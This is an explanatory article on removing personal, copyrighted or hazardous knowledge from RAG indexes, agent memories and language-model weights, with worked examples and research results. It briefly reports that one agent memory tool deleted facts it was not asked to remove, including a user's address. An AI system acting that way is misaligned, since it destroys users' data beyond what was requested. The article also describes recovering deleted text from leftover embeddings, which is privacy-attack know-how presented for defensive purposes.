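# Removing Hazardous or Contested Knowledge from Retrieval Indexes and from Model Weights

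## Where an AI system holds knowledge and what removing it means

An assistant built on a language model can hold knowledge in two places. One is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine its outputs. The other is a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents from which the system fetches text when answering. Operators of these systems face demands to remove knowledge. Privacy law lets individuals ask for the erasure of their personal data, publishers object to copies of their books, and safety teams worry about material that could help someone cause mass harm. What an operator can do depends heavily on where the knowledge is held. Deleting a document from an index is much like deleting a row from a database, but weights have no equivalent entry to delete.

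### How training puts knowledge into weights

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of connected nodes, and each weight is the strength of one connection. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains to lawyers what happens when the model runs. A program splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), passes them through the layers and obtains a probability for every token that could come next. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will give "time" a high probability. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the computer makes the same kind of prediction over a huge body of text and adjusts the weights so that its predictions fit the text better. The sentences that state a fact shift a great many weights slightly, as do all the other sentences in the training data, and no step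 stores the fact in a particular place.

A language model's weights cannot hold most of its training text word for word. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on about 7 terabytes of data. From experiments on smaller models, they estimate that GPT-type models can store roughly 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the larger model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, around one two-thousandth of its training text. For the rest, it relies on generalisation, which means using patterns that hold across many documents.

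Some passages do survive. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorised a training document if someone can reconstruct from it a nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that particular document. They keep this apart from extraction, where a user deliberately gets the model to output the copy, and from regurgitation, where the copy comes out whatever the user intended. Memorisation happens during training, so the text is in the weights even if no user ever prompts for it. (Whether the law treats the weights as a copy is a separate question.)

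Morris and colleagues turn memorisation into a quantity. They ask how many bits the trained model saves when someone encodes a text x, beyond what a reference model of the language in general already saves:

memorised(x) = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, trained model)

H is the length of the shortest encoding, estimated from the probabilities that the models assign to x. The subtraction is there because an output alone proves little. A model that gives the correct value of 2 to the power of 100 may have seen that number in training or calculated it.

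All this makes knowledge in weights hard to remove. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate one training example in a model's parameters and delete it. Strictly, removing it means training a new model on data that leaves the example out. Researchers call this machine unlearning, and they use the same term for methods that change the existing weights and need less computation. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), a proposal for combining both kinds of storage, states that knowledge in an index is easy to update but slows each answer down, while knowledge in parameters is fast to use but requires retraining or rebuilding whenever a fact changes.

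### One question through a retrieval system

Suppose a company runs an assistant on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The assistant's index holds one million passages, which are pieces of documents that it stores and returns whole. A user asks who owned the bakery on Mill Street that went bankrupt in 2009. The answer is in an old article from a local newspaper.

The company's design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, describes a version small enough for a machine with 8 gigabytes of memory. In a system like that, the bakery question would take this route:

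1. Before anyone asks anything, an embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Fasolino's lists have 384 numbers.
2. When the question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a list of the same length.
3. The search compares the question's list e_q with each passage's list e_d by cosine similarity, (e_q · e_d) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_d‖). The result is close to 1 when the two lists point the same way, so the newspaper article can score high even if it has "insolvent" where the user typed "bankrupt".
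4. The system takes the three best passages and pastes their text into a prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer only from that text or else reply "Not enough information".
5. The model, in Fasolino's case Llama 3.1 8B, generates the answer token by token.

None of these steps changes the weights, so a change to the documents shows up in the next answer. Lewis and colleagues demonstrated this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. Their system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with a Wikipedia index from 2016, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with an index from 2018. When the years didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index and 4% for the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index.

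On a separate set of questions, the same system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it must have drawn on its weights or on indirect clues in the passages. Its generator had only 400 million weights, and models with tens of billions can store far more facts that no longer appear in any index.

### Three requests to the same assistant

The company now receives three quite different demands for removal. The former owner of the bakery, a private person, asks it to erase their data. A publisher demands that it take down a book. A biosecurity reviewer flags a set of virology papers as hazardous.

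Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Bogen and colleagues note that a deletion request might have nothing to do with suppressing a model's outputs, and that the article's application to trained models is still debated.

The publisher objects to the assistant reproducing the book's text. Copyright protects a book's expression but not its facts or ideas, so the assistant may keep stating those facts as long as it stops producing text substantially similar to the original.

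The reviewer wants the assistant to lose a capability, wherever it came from. Deleting the flagged papers will not achieve this if the model can learn the same capability from textbooks and other articles in the training data. According to Bogen and colleagues, removal works on discrete pieces of data selected before training and cannot target a general skill that the model has learned across many of them.

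### Deletion, redaction, de-indexing and suppression

Deletion destroys the item. To delete a publisher's book from its index, a company erases the file, the passages cut from it and their embeddings. Redaction deletes or masks part of a document and keeps the rest. If a newspaper article names a baker whose shop closed but also covers other closures, the company can black out the baker's name and leave the article searchable. De-indexing removes a document from search but keeps the document. The company might remove virology papers from an assistant's index and keep them in an archive that vetted staff can open, and anyone with the right access could put them back in the index.

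Suppression stops a system from stating something that it still holds. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, do this by adding to the index. For each topic, they write an entry that combines text about the topic, so that the search will find it, with a requirement to keep the topic confidential. The model receives this requirement along with the question and declines to answer, though its weights are unchanged. The scheme assumes that users cannot bypass the retrieval step. That is reasonable for a closed service, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the confidentiality entry. Output filters are also a form of suppression. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains the information.

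### Why a fact outlives the document that stated it

Even if the company has deleted the newspaper article completely, the index may still hold a trade register that names the Mill Street bakery's owner and a court notice that lists the bakery among the bankruptcies of 2009. Neither document contains the sentence the baker objected to, but a model that receives both can still write it by combining them.

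A deleted fact can also be deduced from other facts that remain in the weights. To study this, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 100 fictitious people in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. One fact to remove was that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. That fact still follows from the dataset's family rules if the model retains that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Wu and colleagues call a removal deep only if nobody can deduce the target from what is left. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives real-world examples. In one, a model seemed after unlearning to have lost the fact that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it kept both links in the chain of ownership between them. Facts can also persist more simply, through paraphrases, aliases and equivalent descriptions, which *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes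 in its tests.

A fact can be split between a model's weights and its retrieval index. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model whose weights held one half of a two-step answer reached the full answer in 96% of cases after receiving one retrieved sentence containing the other half. An audit of the weights alone or the index alone would have found nothing that states the answer.

The obvious remedy is to remove the supporting facts too, but this also damages other knowledge. Wu and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on four models, the largest of them Llama 3 8B. Each method either left the target deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. The problem persists in larger models. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) removed facts about the Harry Potter novels from Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, then measured how often each model still gave its old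 answers about neighbouring facts. With one method, Gemma kept 93% of those answers when only the target facts were removed, but 20% when all the supporting facts were removed as well. For Qwen, the figure fell from 95% to 61%. When they removed only enough supporting facts to break each chain of inference they had found, Gemma kept 84%, but the forgetting was much weaker than with full removal.

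A model can also produce information that appears nowhere in its training data, and searching for supporting documents to remove will not prevent this. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model that has seen many phone numbers may produce a particular one even after every occurrence of it has been removed from the training data. They also describe a user who supplies a person's address and demographic details and gets back something true about that person's health, which the model inferred from data on similar people.

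### Four yardsticks for a removal

Removal is reliable if the knowledge stays gone when someone rephrases the question, supplies a hint or trains the model further. Knowledge can return even without hostile intent. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that, in networks that identify logical clauses, an erased clause could become identifiable again after training on unrelated clauses. One explanation the paper proposes is that erasure often leaves the weights close to their original values, so a small change is enough to undo it.

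Verifiability is whether an outsider, such as the baker or a regulator, can tell that the removal took place. For an index, the operator can let an auditor search it. For weights, evaluators mostly prompt the model and examine its outputs, which shows only how it behaved on those prompts. A statistical alternative is membership inference, which tests whether a given item was in the training data. Morris and colleagues predict that it will be unreliable for the average item in most modern models because the training sets are so large.

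Reversibility concerns who, if anyone, can restore the knowledge. Being able to restore it is sometimes useful, since an operator who has removed the wrong papers will want them back. With open weights, outsiders can restore it too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once its weights are public. The company can replace its own copy, but other people still have the original.

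Collateral loss is the useful knowledge lost along with the target. To measure it, researchers define a forget set, the data that the model should lose, and a retain set, on which its performance should stay the same. Gemma's fall to 20% is a severe case, and two other methods in the same experiment changed all of its old answers about neighbouring facts. The loss is usually easier to foresee in an index, because the operator can read the material before removing it.

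### Closed-book and open-book tests

Before removing anything, the company has to find out which layer an answer comes from. The basic test is to ask the same question twice, once without retrieved documents (closed-book) and once with them (open-book). Benchmark designers already make this distinction. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) offers 1,000 questions on what a model can answer from its parameters alone, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores models separately on that ability and on their use of a search engine.

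O'Brien and colleagues ran the pair of tests on models whose training data they had filtered to keep out dual-use biology. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from paper abstracts and asked the models each one with and without its abstract. The filtered models lacked the knowledge in their weights but did well when the abstract was in the prompt. So the company could train the virology out of its model and still change very little if the flagged papers stayed in the index.

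A wrong answer or a refusal is easy to misread. Fasolino's model answered 83.7% of questions correctly closed-book and 77.6% with retrieved passages. In all 147 runs with three true but irrelevant passages, it replied that it lacked the information, although its weights held most of the answers. The test covered one small model and 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects, and the closed-book runs necessarily used a different instruction. Still, it shows that testing the weights requires turning off both retrieval and the instruction to answer only from the context. A failed open-book answer also doesn't prove that a passage is gone from the index, since the search may have missed it. *In-Cell Learning* tested an index of longer text chunks, and one common search method put the answer among its top five results for only 49% of questions.

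A correct answer can also mislead testers about what a model's weights contain. With retrieval on, the model may have copied the answer from the retrieved passage. A tester can check for this by planting a false answer in the passage and seeing whether the model repeats it. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) does this with "Milan". With retrieval off, the model may have inferred the answer or guessed it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a widely used four-option test of dual-use biology, where chance is 25%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

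If the company's assistant still names the baker when retrieval is off, its weights may hold the newspaper's sentence, or only the register entry and the court notice that imply it. The company needs to know which, because the two cases require different forget sets.

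## Removing material from a retrieval index

When an answer comes from the index, the company can act on the documents themselves. It first has to find every passage that carries the content, because the later steps won't make up for any it misses. It then has to decide what to do with each passage, delete the copies the system has made, and keep the next crawl from bringing the material back.

### Finding every passage

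One document is usually stored as many entries in a retrieval index. Microsoft's Azure AI Search can split a file into chunks, each with its own generated key and a field for the ID of the parent document. A book might be 400 chunks under one parent ID, and a query on that ID will find them all. Microsoft advises operators to look up a chunk and review all its fields before deleting it by key.

Copies filed under other parents take more work. Exact substring matching finds the verbatim ones. For near-copies, a common tool is MinHash, which *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) used to clean training sets. It breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and hashes them. From a small sample of the hashes, it estimates how much two documents overlap:

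J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the two sets of n-grams. The paper counted a matched pair as duplicates only if their edit similarity, 1 − EditDistance(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|), was also above 0.8.

Any threshold for detecting duplicates will narrowly miss some copies. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes an Armenian text collection, checked its duplicate finder against a standard library running the same method. The project's tool flagged 430 of the 449 duplicates the library found in a sample, and the 19 it missed were borderline pairs. In a second comparison, with a tool that cut the text into runs of characters instead of words, the two tools agreed on 99.2% of documents, but only 71.9% of the clusters matched exactly. Clusters matter more for a removal, because the company needs to know which documents are copies of the one it is removing. The number of copies to expect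 also varies widely. The method removed 22.4% of the Armenian corpus and 0.9% of a Russian one from the same crawler.

Word overlap works less well on noisy text, such as scanned newspapers. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) found that neural networks matched duplicate news articles more accurately than hashing or n-gram overlap. Their false positives were typically articles that shared some content. A removal team would want to see those anyway, since the shared part may be a quotation from the text being removed. Paraphrases are harder still to detect. *Rewrite the News* (2026) compared whole articles by the cosine similarity of their embeddings and found the method not effective enough. Comparing single passages or sentences is more promising, but someone will have to read the doubtful cases.

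A translation shares almost no word sequences with its original, so MinHash will miss it. A multilingual embedding model may find it, though for a book it is simpler to start from the publisher's list of licensed translations. Books also quote passages in other languages. *Institutional Books* (2026) counted 124 million duplicated paragraphs in a collection of scanned books, and 5.3% of them appeared in volumes mainly in another language. Some of these are language-detection errors, but the pattern fits legal, classical and liturgical passages that scholars quote in the original. The company should therefore search the whole index for the publisher's text, including documents in other languages.

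Suppose that fifty passages carry the content of the flagged virology papers and matching finds 47 of them. That is 94%, about the same rate as 430 out of 449. If each of the other three has an independent 20% chance of coming up for a query on the subject, the chance that at least one appears is

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or about 49%. Near-identical passages tend to come up together, and in that case the true figure would be closer to 20%. On the other hand, the 20% may itself be too low if the company measured it before the deletion. The search returns only the best few passages, and the 47 used to take most of those places. Once they are gone, the three survivors move up. So the company should test again afterwards, with many differently worded questions.

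*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) measured how entries that survive deletion affect models that look facts up in an external database. It deleted each target fact along with its known aliases, then checked how often the fact still came through. With the same model and procedure, the rate was 3.7% on a plain database and 13.6% on one built to contain many look-alike entries pointing to the same answer. The rate was only 0.7% on the database released with the original models, so a low rate on one index is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

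### Deletion, filters and redaction

The company can delete the publisher's book. It may prefer to keep the virology papers in the index, label them, and use a query-time filter to exclude them from searches by anyone but vetted staff. Pinecone, a hosted vector database, indexes such labels separately and scans only the records that match the filter. Other systems search first and discard blocked results afterwards, which can leave too few passages for the prompt. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026), a proposal for agents that store memories, addresses this by fetching two to three times as many candidates as needed.

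A filter blocks items only on retrieval paths that check the list of blocked items. If a company later adds a second search tool without the filter, users will see the blocked papers again. A filter is easy to lift, which helps when a flag turns out to be wrong, but the text and its embeddings remain stored.

For the newspaper article, the company would rather redact the baker's name. The standard tools use named-entity recognition, in which a model labels the people, places and organisations in a text. *RAT-Bench* (2026), an anonymisation benchmark, found that these tools often black out phrases that look like names but identify nobody. Language models removed identifying details more precisely. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 lowered the risk of re-identification more than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

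Even when every name is removed, the surrounding text may still identify the person. The redacted article still states that the bakery on Mill Street went bankrupt in 2009, and everyone in the town knows who owned it. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested redaction on 20 texts that identify someone by context, for instance as "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor". A small model acting as judge decided that 95% of them still identified their subject after redaction, the same share as with no redaction. After another model had rephrased the texts, the figure was 100%. The sample is tiny, and the judge was given the correct identity, which makes recognition easier. But the paper argues convincingly that the relationships are what the text is about, so removing them would make it useless.

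*SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with a model recovering only 1.53% of the values hidden behind placeholders. That test measured something different, because context rarely helps anyone guess the digits of a phone number, while a few ordinary details together can be enough to recognise a person. The paper cites Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, date of birth and gender single out 87% of the US population. Replacing the hidden values with invented ones worked better than using placeholders, with no recoveries in 100 queries. In a newspaper archive, though, this would lead the assistant to tell users that a fictitious person owned the bakery.

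Redaction also weakens over time. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites Ohm's argument that a dataset can look anonymous on release and become identifiable as other information accumulates. The company's index already contains such information, because the trade register names the owner. The company could make the article vaguer ("a bakery in the town"), delete the whole paragraph, or redact the register as well. In each case, it must compute a new embedding for the passage, because the old one reflects the full text.

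### What happens inside the index

Comparing a query with a million embeddings one by one is slow, so most vector databases search a graph instead. In the most common design, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), each passage is a node with links to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at an entry point, follows links towards the nodes closest to the query, and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. The graph's sparse upper layers let the search move across it quickly, and the bottom layer contains every passage.

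Removing a node breaks the routes that ran through it. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that each node stores only its outgoing links. When the company deletes a passage, the database therefore has to search or scan for the nodes that point to it before it can repair those routes. Many products instead just mark the entry as deleted, using a marker called a tombstone. Searches still pass through the node and compute its distance to the query, but leave it out of the results.

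*Handle deletions in nearest vector search*, which Tibshirani wrote when the Lucene project was planning support for deletions, describes a worst case. If half the documents in a segment are marked as deleted and all of them lie near the query, the search has to go through about half the graph to collect enough live documents. Removing a whole subject comes closer to this case than random deletions would, because the deleted entries lie where queries on that subject land.

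Physical removal comes later, and the delay depends on the product:

- Lucene, the open-source library behind Elasticsearch, writes documents into segments that it never edits. According to Elastic's *Lucene's Handling of Deleted Documents*, deletion sets a bit, and the bytes go only when Lucene merges segments. The largest ones, 5 gigabytes by default, qualify for merging once half their documents are dead. In a worst-case test that kept randomly replacing documents in an index of 100 million, the dead ones hovered between 35% and 60% of the number of live ones. The article predates Lucene 5.0, so current defaults may differ.
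- Azure AI Search skips deleted documents in later queries and reclaims the space in background merges. Microsoft puts these at 24 to 72 hours in one guide, while Microsoft's deletion guide has physical deletion running every few minutes. A cautious operator would plan for the longer figure.
- Pinecone stores data in fixed files called slabs. When it merges slabs, a process known as compaction, the new slab leaves out whatever the tombstones mark. A slab with too many tombstones gets an early rebuild. Its description of the process gives no deadline.
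- Weaviate's *Vector index* documentation gives a cleanup every 300 seconds by default. Operators can also set a minimum number of tombstones per cycle, and the suggested starting point for a shard of 300 million objects is one million. With that setting, fifty deleted passages would presumably have to wait until enough other deletions had piled up.

A success reply to a deletion command is weak evidence that the material is gone. Azure AI Search also returns a success code when the key does not exist, so a mistyped key looks like a completed deletion. Looking up the intended key afterwards should produce a "not found" error. Pinecone's *Check data freshness* also warns of a slight delay before changes reach queries.

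Rebuilding the index from the remaining documents removes both the tombstones and the stale links, but it takes resources and can slow the service down, so researchers have looked for ways to repair the graph in place. On a dataset of ten million vectors, Wu, Jin and colleagues measured 0.022 milliseconds to insert a vector into an HNSW graph and 0.048 to delete one with an existing repair method, Wolverine. For Vamana, a related design, insertion took 0.072 milliseconds and deletion either 0.217 or 1.009, depending on the method. Their own system marks the deleted node, runs a limited search for the nodes around it and connects those to one another. It then raises the deleted node's version number, which invalidates any link the search missed. They report deletions 3 to 19 times as fast as with the best earlier methods. The speedup would matter to a service that deletes constantly, but hardly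 to the company, which has only fifty passages to remove.

Poor repairs also make the search less accurate. After Wu, Jin and colleagues deleted half of a million-vector dataset, searches with Wolverine found 98.8% of the true ten nearest neighbours, down from 99.6%, while one of the Vamana methods lost no accuracy. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) describes a worse problem: repeated deletions and insertions leave some live passages unreachable, so no search returns them. Reading the documents beforehand won't reveal this collateral loss. The company can look for it by searching for a sample of the remaining passages, using each passage's own text as the query.

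The experiment in *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) gives little reason to think that stale links reveal what a deleted passage contained, though some researchers suspect that the leftover graph structure preserves a trace of it. Across 270 deletions in five systems, no deleted record came back among the top 40 results. The average embedding of the top five results did shift after a deletion, and in 53 of 54 comparisons it shifted more than when the researchers deleted a control record from the same cluster. But the control records came from outside the top five. Removing one of the top five results and moving the next one up will shift the average in any database, including one that erases perfectly, and the shift remained even after a full rebuild.

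### Leftover embeddings

The embeddings are a more serious matter because it is often possible to turn these lists of numbers back into text when the text is short, though operators sometimes assume otherwise. Vec2text, a method Morris and others published in 2023, trains one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to refine the guess repeatedly by comparing the guess's embedding with the target. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it reproduced 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. With Mistral's model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. These sentences were short and sometimes formulaic,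 and a typical passage in an index is several times longer.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tried the method on deleted records in *Ghost Vectors*. They loaded 5,000 Wikipedia texts into ChromaDB, an open-source vector database, deleted 500 with the normal command, and then read all 500 embeddings from the index file on disk. In a separate set of 98 biographies of living people, vec2text recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places, but little of the original wording. Some of these matches could be lucky guesses, so they also tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the live data. The method recovered at least one correct detail for 9 of them.

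The results were much weaker elsewhere. On real intensive-care notes, the reconstructed text had almost nothing in common with the original until the researchers trained the model on similar notes, and even then the overlap was partial. They also couldn't read Weaviate's file format, so they inferred from the growth in disk use after the deletion that its vectors had survived. Every reconstruction method reviewed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) needs either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their embeddings. This requirement gives the company little protection, since its embedding model is probably one that anyone can download or query for a small fee.

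An embedding is best treated as a partial copy of its passage, so the company should delete the two together and check that the physical cleanup has run. Some types of index have no delete function and must be rebuilt to remove material, including the type that Chakraborttii and colleagues tested in FAISS, a widely used search library.

### Summaries, caches, agent memories and backups

Some indexes also contain text that a model wrote from the documents. In graph-based retrieval (GraphRAG), a language model extracts people, places and the relations between them, and often writes summaries that combine many sources. A summary of local bankruptcies can still name the baker after the article is deleted. In *Lightfoot*, Allu (2026) reviewed the code of 17 open-source GraphRAG frameworks and found that only five let an operator delete a document. None of them documents or tests whether the resulting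 index matches one that never contained the document.

The time and number of model calls needed to remove material depend heavily on the index's design. LightRAG merges descriptions from several documents, and needed 2,187 model calls and 3.7 hours to remove a tenth of a collection of 11,402 passages. Allu's own system links every extracted fact to the passage it came from and never merges facts. It removed the same material in 14 seconds with no model calls, and the resulting graph was identical to one built from scratch from the remaining documents.

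Allu's deletion routine also removes data that operators easily forget: stored extractions, embeddings held in memory, and query log lines that cite deleted passages. The company should also clear any cache of finished answers, because a cached reply can name the baker without any retrieval.

Agents that remember past conversations make still more copies. If an agent has read the newspaper article for one user, it may have written the baker's name into its notes. In the tests of *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting the stored record did not change how often its content appeared in the agent's answers, summaries, plans and cache. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets in long conversations, had a model write memories from them, and then deleted the secrets in the ordinary way. Someone with all the files and current encryption keys could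 still recover 70. Giving each entry its own key and destroying the deleted entry's key still left 67 recoverable, mostly because the model had copied the secrets into other entries. They also found that mem0, a popular memory tool, writes the text of a deleted memory into its history table.

One remedy makes each memory's encryption key depend on the keys of everything the model saw while writing it, so destroying one key makes every memory derived from that item unreadable. This removed every secret, but also a lot of other material. Deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.

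Asking an agent to forget something is no substitute for deleting it from the index. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that such requests have no effect in most memory systems. A basic RAG system stores the request as another entry, which adds a passage about the material the user wanted removed. Another system, LangMem, deleted facts it hadn't been asked to remove, including the user's street address. Commercial products can require several separate deletions. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT users have to deal with saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps one by one.

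Backups preserve the index as it was when they were made, and rebuilding the index later doesn't change them. The company can set an expiry date for backups and keep a list of removals to repeat whenever it restores one. It can also encrypt the material and later destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered nothing after they encrypted the deleted vectors and discarded the key, but they caution that an ordinary database deletion can leave the key readable on the disk.

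### Keeping the material out

A program called an indexer usually refills an index from a source, such as a website or a folder of files, so material has to be removed from both the index and the source. If a company deletes passages from the index but leaves the file in the folder, the next full run may add them again. If it deletes the file first, the passages can stay in the index. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage* explains that the indexer does not track deletions at the source. The safe order is to flag the file as deleted, run the indexer so that it removes the passages, and only then erase the file. The indexer has to be set up to detect these flags from its first run. If it was not, Microsoft suggests building a new index.

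Systems with several stages need a deletion check at each one. In *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, Greentree described a setup on Microsoft's platform with two indexes in a row. When a source file was removed, its text disappeared from the first index but remained in the second, final one.

When the company doesn't control the source, it needs to check each new document against a list of removed items. Web addresses alone aren't enough to identify these items, because the newspaper may move its archive or another site may republish the article. An exact hash of the text fails after any edit, however small. MinHash signatures tolerate small changes, and the company can store them without keeping the article itself. Paraphrases and translations will still get through, so the questions used to test the removal are worth rerunning after every large crawl. *Machine Unlearning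 for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists re-ingestion among the things to verify, along with aliases, overlapping chunks and stale snapshots.

### Live web search

If the assistant also searches the live web, the company has no document to delete. The article may still be on the newspaper's own site, and only the newspaper can remove it. Privacy law determines whether a search engine must stop listing it. The company can only block sources, by having its search tool discard results from certain addresses or whole domains before any text reaches the model.

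Blocking a single address leaves the rest of the site in the index but misses copies of the article at other addresses. There may well be several copies in a news market like Armenia's, where more than a fifth of the collected documents were duplicates. Blocking the newspaper's whole domain removes every copy on that site, along with everything else the paper has published, but leaves copies on other sites.

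A better complement is to compare each fetched page with the signatures of the removed passages before the page enters the prompt. This catches close copies wherever they are, but it delays each page slightly. The check has to cover search snippets too, since a two-line preview can name the baker even if the assistant never opens the page. It works less well for the virology papers, because their content may be spread over many sites in different words. A blocklist can only cover the sources that someone has already found.

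## Removing knowledge from model weights

If the assistant still names the baker with retrieval turned off, cleaning the index won't help, and the company has to change the model itself. Most research on removing knowledge from language models adjusts the existing weights, which takes far less compute than retraining. The result is usually judged by how closely it matches a model retrained without the data to be removed.

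### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

Training involves chance. The computer shuffles the data and works through it in small random batches, so two runs on the same text end with different weights. For this reason, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define unlearning by comparing distributions of models instead of two single models. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, F the forget set, and U a procedure that removes F from a trained model. Unlearning is exact when

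U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D ∖ F)

Exact unlearning requires that training on F and then unlearning it produce each possible model exactly as often as training without F would. A weight file can't show whether this holds, because the same data can lead to different weights and different data can lead to the same weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* points out that a list of prompts can't show it either, because exactness concerns the whole distribution, not agreement on a finite set of questions.

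Approximate unlearning aims at the same result without promising it. Certified removal is approximate unlearning with a proved limit on the error. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), the limit is a ratio. For a single record x and any set T of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P[U(A(D), x) ∈ T] / P[A(D ∖ x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε

T can stand for any property that someone might check, such as "the model completes the baker's name". With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. If 20% of retrained models would have the property, then between 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models have it, so the check reveals very little about whether x was ever in the training data. A looser version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, allows a small extra slack δ:

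P[U(A(D), x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D ∖ x) ∈ T] + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning.

The bound limits a record's influence on the model, but the model may still contain the facts in that record. Even if a certificate covers the removal of the newspaper article, the model might still name the baker, because a model retrained without the article could have learned the name from the trade register.

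The 2019 method removes a record with a Newton step, a calculation that uses the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate where the weights would have settled without that record. Because the estimate is slightly off, the operator adds enough random noise to the loss during training to hide the error. The proof requires a loss with a single best solution, which linear models can have but neural networks generally don't. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) found that when even a simple model has very many parameters, the noise needed after one Newton step also corrupts parts of the model that should stay intact. A second step reduces the noise scale needed to remove one record out of n from roughly 1/√n to roughly 1/n.

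None of this applies to a language model, because the curvature table has an entry for every pair of weights. For 8 billion weights, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the computation intractable.

### Retraining and sharded training

Retraining on everything except the forget set removes that data's influence exactly, because the new model never trains on it, but it takes about as much compute as the original training. Bourtoule and colleagues confirmed that training time grows in proportion to the number of samples, so leaving one article out of a huge corpus saves almost no time. A company that downloaded an open-weight model often can't retrain it at all, because the developer never published the training data.

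Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce the computation that exact unlearning requires. The operator splits the training data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each one independently. The system then combines the models' predictions by vote or by averaging. A record can influence only the model trained on its shard, so removing the record means retraining only that model. The operator also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last save made before the deleted record was added.

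Take 20 equal shards and ten deletion requests that fall on them at random. A given shard escapes one request with probability 0.95, and all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The expected number of shards touched is

20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 8.0

If the operator handles the ten requests together, it therefore redoes about 40% of the training, before any saving from the slices. Handling them one by one would require ten shard retrainings, or 50%. The benefit of sharding shrinks as the number of requests grows. Sixty requests would touch 19 of the 20 shards, which is consistent with Bourtoule and colleagues' observation that sharding stops being worthwhile at about three requests per shard.

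In their tests, with 20 shards of 50 slices each, handling eight removal requests on a set of shopping records took 4.63 times less work than full retraining, and accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points. By the arithmetic above, sharding alone gives about a threefold saving for eight requests, so slicing accounted for the rest. Results were much worse on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The speed-up for 39 requests was 1.36 times, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model saw too few examples of each category. Starting from pretrained models cut the accuracy loss to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data.

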